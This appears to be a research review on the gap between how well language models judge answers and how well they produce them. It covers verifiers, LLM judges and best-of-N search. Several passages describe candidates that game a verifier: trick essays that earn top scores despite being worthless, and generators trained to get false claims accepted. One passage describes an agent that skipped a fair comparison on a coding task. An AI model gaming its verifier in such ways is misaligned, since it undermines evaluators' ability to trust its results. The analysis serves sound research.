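Checking is also harder when someone is trying to get a bad answer accepted. Someone writing a malicious program can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while a reviewer has to examine the whole program. Once somebody finds the flaw, though, others can often confirm it by exploiting it. A second model could therefore search for flaws and report them in a form that people can check. This would catch some bad programs, but even after people had confirmed and fixed every reported flaw, others could remain.

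Best-of-N search picks the answer that the verifier scores highest, so it has a good chance of picking a wrong answer that happens to score well, even if the generator has no intent to deceive.

### How to measure whether a model judges better than it produces

Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model is better at judging answers than at producing them, but comparing the two success rates directly can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and, when asked to judge its answers, accepts them all. Its judgements are right 90% of the time, but they are useless for choosing between answers.

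Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, instead measure how much the judgements improve the answers. For a generator G and a verifier V, they define the generation–verification gap as

gap(G, V) = J(G reweighted by V) − J(G)

where J is the average score of the answers. If every answer is simply right or wrong, J is the share that are right. Reweighting changes the probability of each answer y to a problem x, making it proportional to

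G(y | x) × w(V(x, y))

Here G(y | x) is the original probability, V(x, y) is the verifier's score for the answer, and w turns that score into a weight. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If the same model generates and verifies, the gap measures how much it can improve its own answers by filtering them.

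Suppose a model generates 100 answers to a problem and 40 are right. It then checks them, accepting 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. So 64% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, a gap of 24 points. A model that accepted every answer would have a gap of zero.

A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than one point, however well it verifies answers. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap by dividing the improvement on each problem by the largest possible improvement and averaging the results. In the example, the largest possible improvement is 60 points, so the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

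### Small models cannot check a small sudoku

Song and colleagues tested several families of open models. Each model generated 128 answers to each problem and then judged each answer. On mathematics problems, with nearly every judging method, the smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

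The table gives results for larger versions of Qwen-2 on two other tasks, answering factual questions from Natural Questions and solving 4 × 4 sudokus. For the factual questions, the gap is the better result from two ways of filtering.

| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answers correct | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions, gap in points | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
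| Sudoku, answers correct | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku, gap in points | 0.04 | −0.07 | 17.0 |

Checking a 4 × 4 sudoku means looking at twelve groups of four numbers. The largest model did this well enough to raise its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, but the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains a lot of checked mathematics and very few checked sudokus. Complexity theory doesn't help predict this result, because there are only 288 completed 4 × 4 grids and a computer program could solve any of these puzzles by trying them all.

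On factual questions, even the largest model gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model needs the same knowledge to recognise the right answer as to give it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine tasks. Filtering helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions that depend on general or specialist knowledge. They attribute part of the difference to computation, and give matrix multiplication as a task where checking offers no shortcut, although Rūsiņš Freivalds published one in the 1970s. To check whether A × B = C, a computer can pick a random column of numbers x and compare A(Bx) with Cx. For 100 × 100 matrices, this takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the ordinary method, and repeating the check with new random columns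 makes a wrong product very unlikely to pass. But a language model benefits only if it knows this method and carries it out correctly.

### A small gap can have two causes

Some of the strongest models in the study by Lu, Teehan and colleagues gained the least from checking their own answers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, hardly improved. They had probably already checked their work while reasoning. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This explanation is plausible, though counting phrases doesn't show that the checks worked. A further check only helps with errors that a model can recognise and hasn't already corrected, so a small gain can mean either that the model is bad at judging answers or that it has already corrected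 the errors it can recognise.

Training can also shrink the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on those of their own answers to school mathematics problems that they had accepted as correct, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few tries but less likely to solve it within many, possibly because they had rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

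Checking and solving are partly separate skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not make them correspondingly better at checking their solutions. But training them only to check improved their solving about as much as training them to solve did, and sometimes more. The models trained to check also used much shorter reasoning.

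For harder mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares models' judgements with those of human experts, who spent more than 500 hours marking proofs step by step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own proofs. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, so a higher score for judging means that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

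This is good evidence that strong models can judge answers better than they produce them, at least in mathematics. They still missed many errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other two models' proofs. Many weaker models accepted nearly every step, so the advantage probably depends on being fairly good at mathematics.

### How models learn, forget and update facts

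The results on factual questions suggest that the gap may have different causes in different subjects. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, divide it into three kinds:

| Kind of gap | Example | Why judging may be easier |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Recognising a name but not recalling it | Saying yes or no takes less than producing the whole answer |
| Computational | Checking a sudoku | Checking may take fewer steps than solving |
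| Aesthetic | Recognising great writing without being able to write it | Unclear, and there is no objective way to measure the result |

They call solving "provably" harder than checking for many problems of the computational kind, but for problems in NP this is still a conjecture.

To study the factual kind, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that no model had seen before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), at two sizes each, on ten differently worded sentences for every fact. As training went on, they asked each model to supply the answer, confirm the correct answer and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

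All eight models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could recall them. Most later became good at both, but when training ended the smaller Phi-4 model still recognised more facts than it could recall. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to recall the invented facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

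In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one, but accepted both when asked to judge them. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Real news has the same effect, because reporters covering a new prime minister rarely add that naming the previous one is now incorrect. A model used as a verifier might therefore accept an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

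Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. When asked to check scores, it confirmed 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The models could both recall and recognise well-covered facts, such as recent share index prices, but could do neither for facts with less coverage, such as old lottery numbers. They also had trouble with weekly music charts, where they were more likely to accept a wrong song for a position if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

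### Why two studies of facts disagree

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues found a large one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the training data covered the facts in Natural Questions so well that the models had already learned both to recall and to recognise them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly.

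The two studies also differed in which answers the models had to judge. Davidson and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves and always included the correct one. Song and colleagues used only answers that the model had produced, so the wrong ones were answers it was already likely to give. A model that rejects a random basketball score may still accept a wrong score that it generated itself.

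If GPT-5.4 could reject its own wrong NBA scores as reliably as it rejects the planted ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. The Natural Questions results suggest that the real gain would be much smaller. Song and colleagues' test is more relevant to search, because search depends on how well the verifier judges answers that the generator actually produces. Davidson and colleagues' test is closer to the case where a person brings an answer and asks whether it is right.

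### The Generative AI Paradox

An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), seems to contradict the idea that models judge answers better than they produce them. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a conversation and summarising an article. In one version of each task, the model or person wrote an answer, and in the other they picked the correct answer from several options. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them.

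The researchers also asked models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

However, the paradox is about how models compare with people. It predicts that if a model and a person produce equally good answers, the person will understand those answers better. A model can fit this prediction and still judge answers better than it produces them, as long as people judge them better still. In the study's image results, for example, the models that picked images to match a description were right more often than the image generator, but people picked correctly even more often. So the study doesn't show that the generation–verification gap is negative.

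Its results on subtle errors are more of a concern for search, because a good generator's mistakes are usually subtle. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of an article, it was always right if the wrong options were off topic, but right only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. People did about equally well with both. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

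## Learned verifiers and how well they pick answers across domains

Learned verifiers, which developers use where a subject has no exact check, differ in what they learn from and what they produce:

| Design | Learns from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | Whole answers marked right or wrong | The probability that an answer is right |
| Step scorer | Single steps marked right or wrong | A probability for each step |
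| Reasoning verifier | Worked examples of checking, then rewards for correct verdicts | A written critique and a verdict |
| General model used as a judge | No training for the role, only a prompt | A score, a verdict or a preference between two answers |

### Scoring whole answers or single steps

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) describes an outcome scorer trained at OpenAI. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked a solution right if its final number matched the answer key. A second model learned to predict these marks. To answer a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one the second model rated most likely to be right. With this scorer, a generator with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that had a single try. AlphaCode 2's scorer also outputs an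 estimate of how likely a solution is to be right.

An answer key makes training data easy to label, but a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and the scorer then learns to score that reasoning highly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) instead used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in 75,000 solutions. Its scorer estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If three steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the solution gets 0.34, so one doubtful step is enough to give it a low score. In a test with 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the step scorer chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome scorer and 69.6% for a majority vote.

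Marking steps by hand is slow, so Math-Shepherd, a later step scorer, labels them automatically. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. This can still mislabel steps, because a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

### Verifiers that reason before they judge

A reasoning verifier writes out its checks before judging an answer, whereas a scorer gives only a number and has no room to work anything out. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to check mathematics in two directions. Working forward, the model splits a solution into steps and checks that each follows from the one before, running Python code for the calculations. Working backward, it starts from the final answer and checks that it meets every condition in the problem.

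The researchers first trained the verifier on 15,000 examples of checking that a language model had written, keeping only examples with the right verdict. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The system ranks candidates by the probability that the verifier gives to the word "True" as its verdict. The table shows how often each verifier picked a right answer from 128 candidates.

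| Verifier | MATH500 | School problems (GSM8K) | Chinese university entrance exam | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer, 70 billion parameters | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Step scorer, 7 billion | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to judge | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check with code | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

On MATH500, the small reasoning model beat an outcome scorer more than fifteen times its size with only a prompt, and most of its advantage was present before any special training. Training and tools added another 6.6 points. The AIME results are less certain because the contest has only 30 problems and the top two verifiers differ by two. The step scorer was still the best on the easy school problems.

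Running code helps a verifier with calculations, but a medical verifier needs facts. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing medical verifiers search for information only once, so they can't look up questions that arise partway through a check. Their system, Med-TIV, can search while it checks an answer.

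### Checking proofs written in ordinary language

A proof in ordinary language is a harder test for a verifier than a numerical answer, because it has no final number to compare and Lean cannot read it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a verifier for such proofs, which Shao and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It lists the faults it finds and gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts marked a set of proofs on the same scale. During training, the verifier's reward for its score was

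1 − |its score − the expert's score|

This reward gives full marks to a verifier that scores a bad proof 0, even if the verifier invented the faults it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and included its rating in the reward. By this model's ratings, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the scores remained as accurate as before.

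DeepSeek also used the verifier to train its proof generator. For the hardest problems, the finished system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best ones to fix the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students, it scored 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. These results are strong evidence that a learned verifier can guide search without an exact check. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof wrong, so DeepSeek could get consistent marks from its experts.

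### Best-of-N with a noisy score

Suppose that a verifier's scores are only roughly right. How much does best-of-N lose? Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its score, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

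where Z is noise that has nothing to do with the scores. The system picks the candidate with the highest P. Since P carries no information about Z, the noise in the chosen candidate averages zero, and its expected quality is

ρ × E[highest P among N candidates]

A perfect verifier has ρ = 1, so a noisy one gets exactly ρ times the perfect gain, whatever the number of candidates.

For example, if a model writes essays whose true marks are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 essays will be on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect verifier would therefore pick an essay worth about 85 on average, while a verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true marks would pick one worth about 73. Generating more essays can make up for this noise, but the noisy verifier would need about 570 essays to match what a perfect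 verifier gets from 10.

Real errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. Suppose one essay in a thousand is worthless but contains a trick that earns it the top score. Such essays are far too rare to change the correlation much, but the last row of the table shows how they affect the average mark of the chosen essay.

| Essays drawn | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 60 | 75 | 85 | 92 |
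| Correlation of 0.5 | 60 | 68 | 73 | 76 |
| The same, with one essay in 1,000 that fools the verifier | 60 | 67 | 66 | 28 |

A pool of a thousand essays contains at least one trick essay 63% of the time, and the system submits a trick essay whenever there is one. More search then makes the result worse, whereas in the normal case it can only help, even with a weak verifier, as long as ρ is above zero.

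Reddy and Karmakar produced this decline in an experiment with tiny programs built from six arithmetic operations. The exact verifier ran each program, while the learned verifier, a simple statistical model, predicted a program's quality from which operations it contained and in what order. As N rose to 2,048, the share of test outputs matched by the exact verifier's picks rose from 8% to 83%. With the learned verifier, the share peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 10% at 2,048, while its scores kept rising. In a larger set of about ten billion possible programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of falling.

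Larger models show the same effect. Cobbe and colleagues found that their scorer's results got worse beyond about 400 solutions per problem. In the comparison by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, the step scorer EurusPRM-Stage2 picked a correct answer for 66.0% of school problems when choosing from 32 candidates, but for only 57.5% when choosing from 128.

The formula can also underestimate how well a verifier picks answers. Reddy and Karmakar report language-model judges whose scores correlated at only about 0.12 with the results of running the programs. With 32 candidates, the judges' picks still achieved 74% of what an exact check achieved. Correlation measures how well the scores fit across all candidates, but best-of-N depends only on which candidate scores highest. A rank-based correlation predicted the judges' results much better, with a median error of about 4%.

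### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case so far for a general verifier. It applies one method to coding, robotics and medicine, using general models without any further training. The method targets a weakness of ordinary judges, which often give two candidates the same score. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025, scored pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, 27% of the comparisons were ties.

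When a judge writes "5", only its token probabilities show whether it put nearly all the probability on 5 or split it between 5 and 4. Suppose it gives one candidate a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 3. A judge that only writes a score would most likely write 5 for both. The expected scores are 4.6 and 4.1, so ranking by expected score puts the first candidate ahead.

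Kwok and colleagues average this expected score over several criteria and several repeats. For a task x and a candidate τ, the score is

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here C is the number of criteria, K the number of repeats and G the number of levels on the scale. The model assigns probability p to level v_g, and φ converts the level to a number. Most of the tests use a 20-level scale, with the levels written as letters so that each is a single token.

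For coding tasks, the criteria are that the candidate meets every requirement, its output has the expected form, and the logs are free of errors. The next table shows pairwise accuracy, which is how often the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
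| From 1 repeat to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From any one criterion to all three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains can't be added together, because the first two rows probably end at the same setting, with 20 levels and 16 repeats. The test used 200 attempts from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Repeats remove random variation in the scores but not the verifier's consistent mistakes. Even the best setting ranks a failed attempt above a successful one more than a fifth of the time.

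One example shows both the method's benefit and its limits. The task was to write a faster version of a slow database query that returned the same results. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. Another stopped waiting and ran the original query on a copy of the database with extra indexes, so it never made a fair comparison, and its query failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the problem but described it mildly. In 100 trials, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, equivalent to 56 correct choices if ties are split evenly. Using the expected score on the same scale gave 69 correct choices. With 20 levels, it gave 77 correct choices but preferred the failed attempt in the other 23 trials, which the ordinary judge never did.

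Comparing every pair of candidates gets expensive, so the system runs a shorter tournament:

1. It places the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any preference for a position.
2. It picks the candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. It compares all the other candidates with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
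4. It submits the candidate with the best average result.

On Terminal-Bench, with 20 candidates per task, single attempts succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing a candidate through a tournament between all pairs raised the success rate to 67.4%. Comparing candidates only against three of them, called pivots, reached 66.2% with about a third of the comparisons.

### How much of the available gain it recovers

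The share recovered is the improvement over a single attempt, divided by the improvement an oracle would make with the same candidates. Kwok and colleagues report all the figures needed for two coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Single attempt | Selected | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
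| SWE-bench Verified | One each from three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so selecting answers with the verifier added about three solved tasks, while an oracle would have added eight. The SWE-bench result is weaker than it looks because one of the three generators, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% of the issues by itself. Always submitting its answer would have achieved a third of the improvement without a verifier.

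In medicine, Kwok and colleagues used MedAgentBench, where an agent works with simulated patient records. Selecting among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. An oracle could reach at most 100%, so this is at least a tenth of the available gain.

In the robotics test, the verifier instead watched two videos of a robot following the same instruction and chose the one that showed more progress. It chose correctly for 87.4% of 500 pairs, closing about 75% of the gap between random guessing (50%) and perfect choice. An ordinary judge using the same model scored 70.8%, and RoboReward-8B, a specialist model trained on about 45,000 robot recordings, scored 81.4%. The verifier's general model beat the specialist, but it was more than four times as large and judged each pair eight times. With one evaluation per pair, it scored 81.5%, about the same as the specialist.

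Choosing between two videos is easier than finding the one good attempt among several, so the robotics figure does not mean that the method works better in robotics than in coding. On AIME mathematics problems, selecting answers with the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0%, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary judge that scored each answer separately.

These results support the idea of a general verifier. One method helped in every domain without new training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the results of GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, so a verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the generator. But people still wrote the criteria for each domain, and in coding the method missed most of the available gain.

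The method also needs token probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. To get around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and give the scores. With one evaluation, this setup ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores.

### Why a judge can agree with the ratings and still choose badly

Developers often test a judge by measuring how closely its scores match reference ratings across many prompts. A judge can do well on this test and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. For example, a judge that gives 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one will do well if the reference ratings are also higher for easy questions.

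In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from similar Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, and achieved 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would give over random choice.

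Other judges did better or worse on a sample of 500 of these prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The wide range suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal for open-ended conversation. However, the reference ratings only estimate quality, so a judge may score well partly because its preferences match those reflected in the ratings.

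How well a judge scores also depends on the candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain it recovered rose to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating good answers. In search, the candidates usually come from one generator and tend to be alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. In a trial of that kind with 24 prompts, selection recovered 2.2% of the gain.

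Asking the judge to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share recovered from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of the pairs included an obviously bad answer. In a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. Direct comparison clearly helped in the tournaments on contest programs and command-line tasks, so its value may depend on whether the answers differ in a way the judge can check.

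### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers may work when no single one is good enough. A simple average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one, and measuring each verifier's accuracy normally requires problems with known answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) introduced Weaver, which estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

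A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three judges accept or reject answers, each is as likely to be wrong about a good answer as about a bad one, and their mistakes are independent. If judge i is right with probability qᵢ, let aᵢ = 2qᵢ − 1. Two judges then agree with probability

(1 + aᵢaⱼ) / 2

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, the products of each pair's a values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so judge 1 is right (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, without using any known answers. The system can then give the better judges more weight.

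Weaver combined reward models and language-model judges of up to 70 billion parameters to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. It averaged 87.7% on a group of mathematics, science and general knowledge tests, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, but a model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate their combined score, kept nearly all of the accuracy.

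Weaver's tests all had definite answers, many of them multiple choice. The calculation also fails if the judges share mistakes, because it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy and so overestimates their reliability. This is a realistic danger, since Iyengar's eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers to MATH problems.

### Uneven transfer between subjects

A general verifier has to work on subjects outside its training. Lightman and colleagues trained their step scorer on MATH problems and tested it on new physics, chemistry, calculus and competition questions. It picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. But these questions all call for the same kind of calculation as the training problems, so the result shows only that the scorer generalises to closely related subjects.

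Judges of general conversation transfer less evenly. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated two Qwen3 judges with new human votes from Chatbot Arena. To estimate how reliable each verdict is, they average the model's internal activity just before past correct verdicts and subtract the average for wrong ones. The more closely the activity before a new verdict matches this difference, the more reliable they consider the verdict. In training, they then give more weight to mistakes among the less reliable verdicts and repeat old examples where the reliability estimate was badly wrong.

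The table compares the larger judge with the better of two standard training methods. The benchmarks use different measures of success, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Benchmark | Standard training | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Auto-J (preferences in varied situations) | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| JudgeBench (one answer is objectively correct) | 60.5% | 62.1% |
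| LLMBar (attractive answers that ignore the instructions) | 57.1% | 70.2% |

The improvement was 13 points on LLMBar but less than two on JudgeBench, which is the closest of the four to choosing a correct answer in search. The updated judges also became worse at safety questions on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Repeating selected old examples restored some of the lost accuracy but slightly lowered the score on MT-Bench. The same feedback can therefore improve a judge in one area and harm it in another, and an average score would hide the loss.

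Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how well models check their own work without outside help. They began with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, barely better than guessing. After a round of training on solutions it had sorted itself, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. In a version with one billion parameters, the share of correct verdicts rose only from 51% to 57%.

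The training also raised the 4B model's success at solving the puzzles from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training with verdicts from an exact check raised it to 46.6%, so training with the model's own verdicts achieved about 60% of that gain. Qi and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a broad collection of problems that included proofs and science questions. The model improved by only 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on problems with tables of data. They suspect that the model could not tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones. This may be so, but the new problems had no answer key with which to test that explanation, and the model already solved 76% of MATH500, which left less room to improve.

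## Why a general verifier is harder to build than a general generator

One language model can write code, contracts and diagnoses, but learned verifiers choose well among answers in some subjects and poorly in others. Whether this will last depends partly on what a general verifier would have to do. A verifier is as general as a generator if, wherever the generator sometimes succeeds, using the verifier to choose among its answers achieves most of the improvement over a single try that a perfect verifier would, say at least half. The verifier may reject some correct answers, and it doesn't have to handle questions the generator never gets right.

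This standard is hard to meet. Suppose a model writes 200 legal memos and 10 of them are sound. A random pick is sound 5% of the time and an oracle always finds a sound one, so recovering half of the improvement means succeeding 52.5% of the time. A verifier that accepts 80% of sound memos and 20% of faulty ones would accept 8 sound memos and 38 faulty ones, so a random pick from the accepted memos would be sound only 17% of the time. To reach 52.5% while still accepting 80% of the sound memos, the verifier could accept no more than about 4% of the faulty ones. This search can therefore work with a generator that is right only once in 20 tries, but it needs a verifier that is right much more than 80% of the time.

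Reddy and Karmakar set a stricter standard. Their verifier must be sound, meaning that its verdicts follow the truth, and checking a candidate must take far less work than writing one. It must also be robust under optimisation, meaning that a generator trained to fool it cannot regularly get false claims accepted. A panel of senior lawyers might meet the first definition but need too much work per check to meet this one. A model that chose well among 200 memos would also meet the first definition, but might fail once developers used its scores as a training reward.

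According to Reddy and Karmakar, verifiers with all three properties exist only where a proof checker, a running program or the rules of a game can decide whether an answer is correct. They call this shortage the verification gap. (The similarly named generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.) They consider the verification gap the main limit on progress, because models have improved most where such verifiers exist, and they argue that it causes other shortages, such as that of training data. Models could write unlimited training data for themselves if something could reliably check it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by playing against itself and using the rules of the game to determine who won.

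### Sorting functions and merger memos

Two tasks show where the difficulty comes from. In the first, a generator writes 200 Python functions that should sort a list of integers in increasing order. In the second, it writes 200 memos about an invented merger in which a company wants to buy 30% of a rival and the right to veto the rival's budget. The law requires companies to notify the competition authority if their combined sales exceed €400 million and the buyer gains control. Each memo must say whether the companies have to notify the authority, and why.

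| | Sorting functions | Merger memos |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the labels come from? | A program makes random lists and confirms that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input | Lawyers read the memos, or the authority rules on the deal |
| What does checking cost? | With 1,000 lists per function, 200,000 short runs | At an hour per memo, five weeks of a lawyer's time |
| Which errors survive? | Slowness on very long lists, or faults on inputs that the program never tries | A wrong view of what counts as control, or a side agreement that nobody noticed |

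Anyone can check the memo's combined sales figure by adding up the two companies' sales, but deciding whether a budget veto amounts to control is difficult.

The argument that a general verifier is harder to build than a general generator has six premises:

1. Almost every subject has text for a generator to imitate, but few have reliable labels of right and wrong.
2. A generator needs one success, while a verifier must reject every tempting error.
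3. Search brings forward the errors that the verifier misses.
4. Criteria differ by subject, and people often leave them unstated or disagree about them.
5. Some verdicts need an experiment, an expert or years of waiting.
6. A verifier built from similar data shares the generator's mistakes.

### Text is plentiful and labels are scarce

A model can learn to write merger memos from the briefings that law firms publish. To learn to judge them, it also needs examples of bad memos that someone has marked as bad, and firms have little reason to publish those.

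Learning theory has a precise version of this difference. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that sees correct examples of an unknown rule, one at a time, and never a wrong one. Suppose the rule is either "every whole number" or "every whole number from some starting point upwards". After seeing 3, 4 and 7, a generator can write 8, which is correct whatever the starting point, and can keep counting upwards forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list of possible rules, even an infinite one, some algorithm will eventually write only correct new examples.

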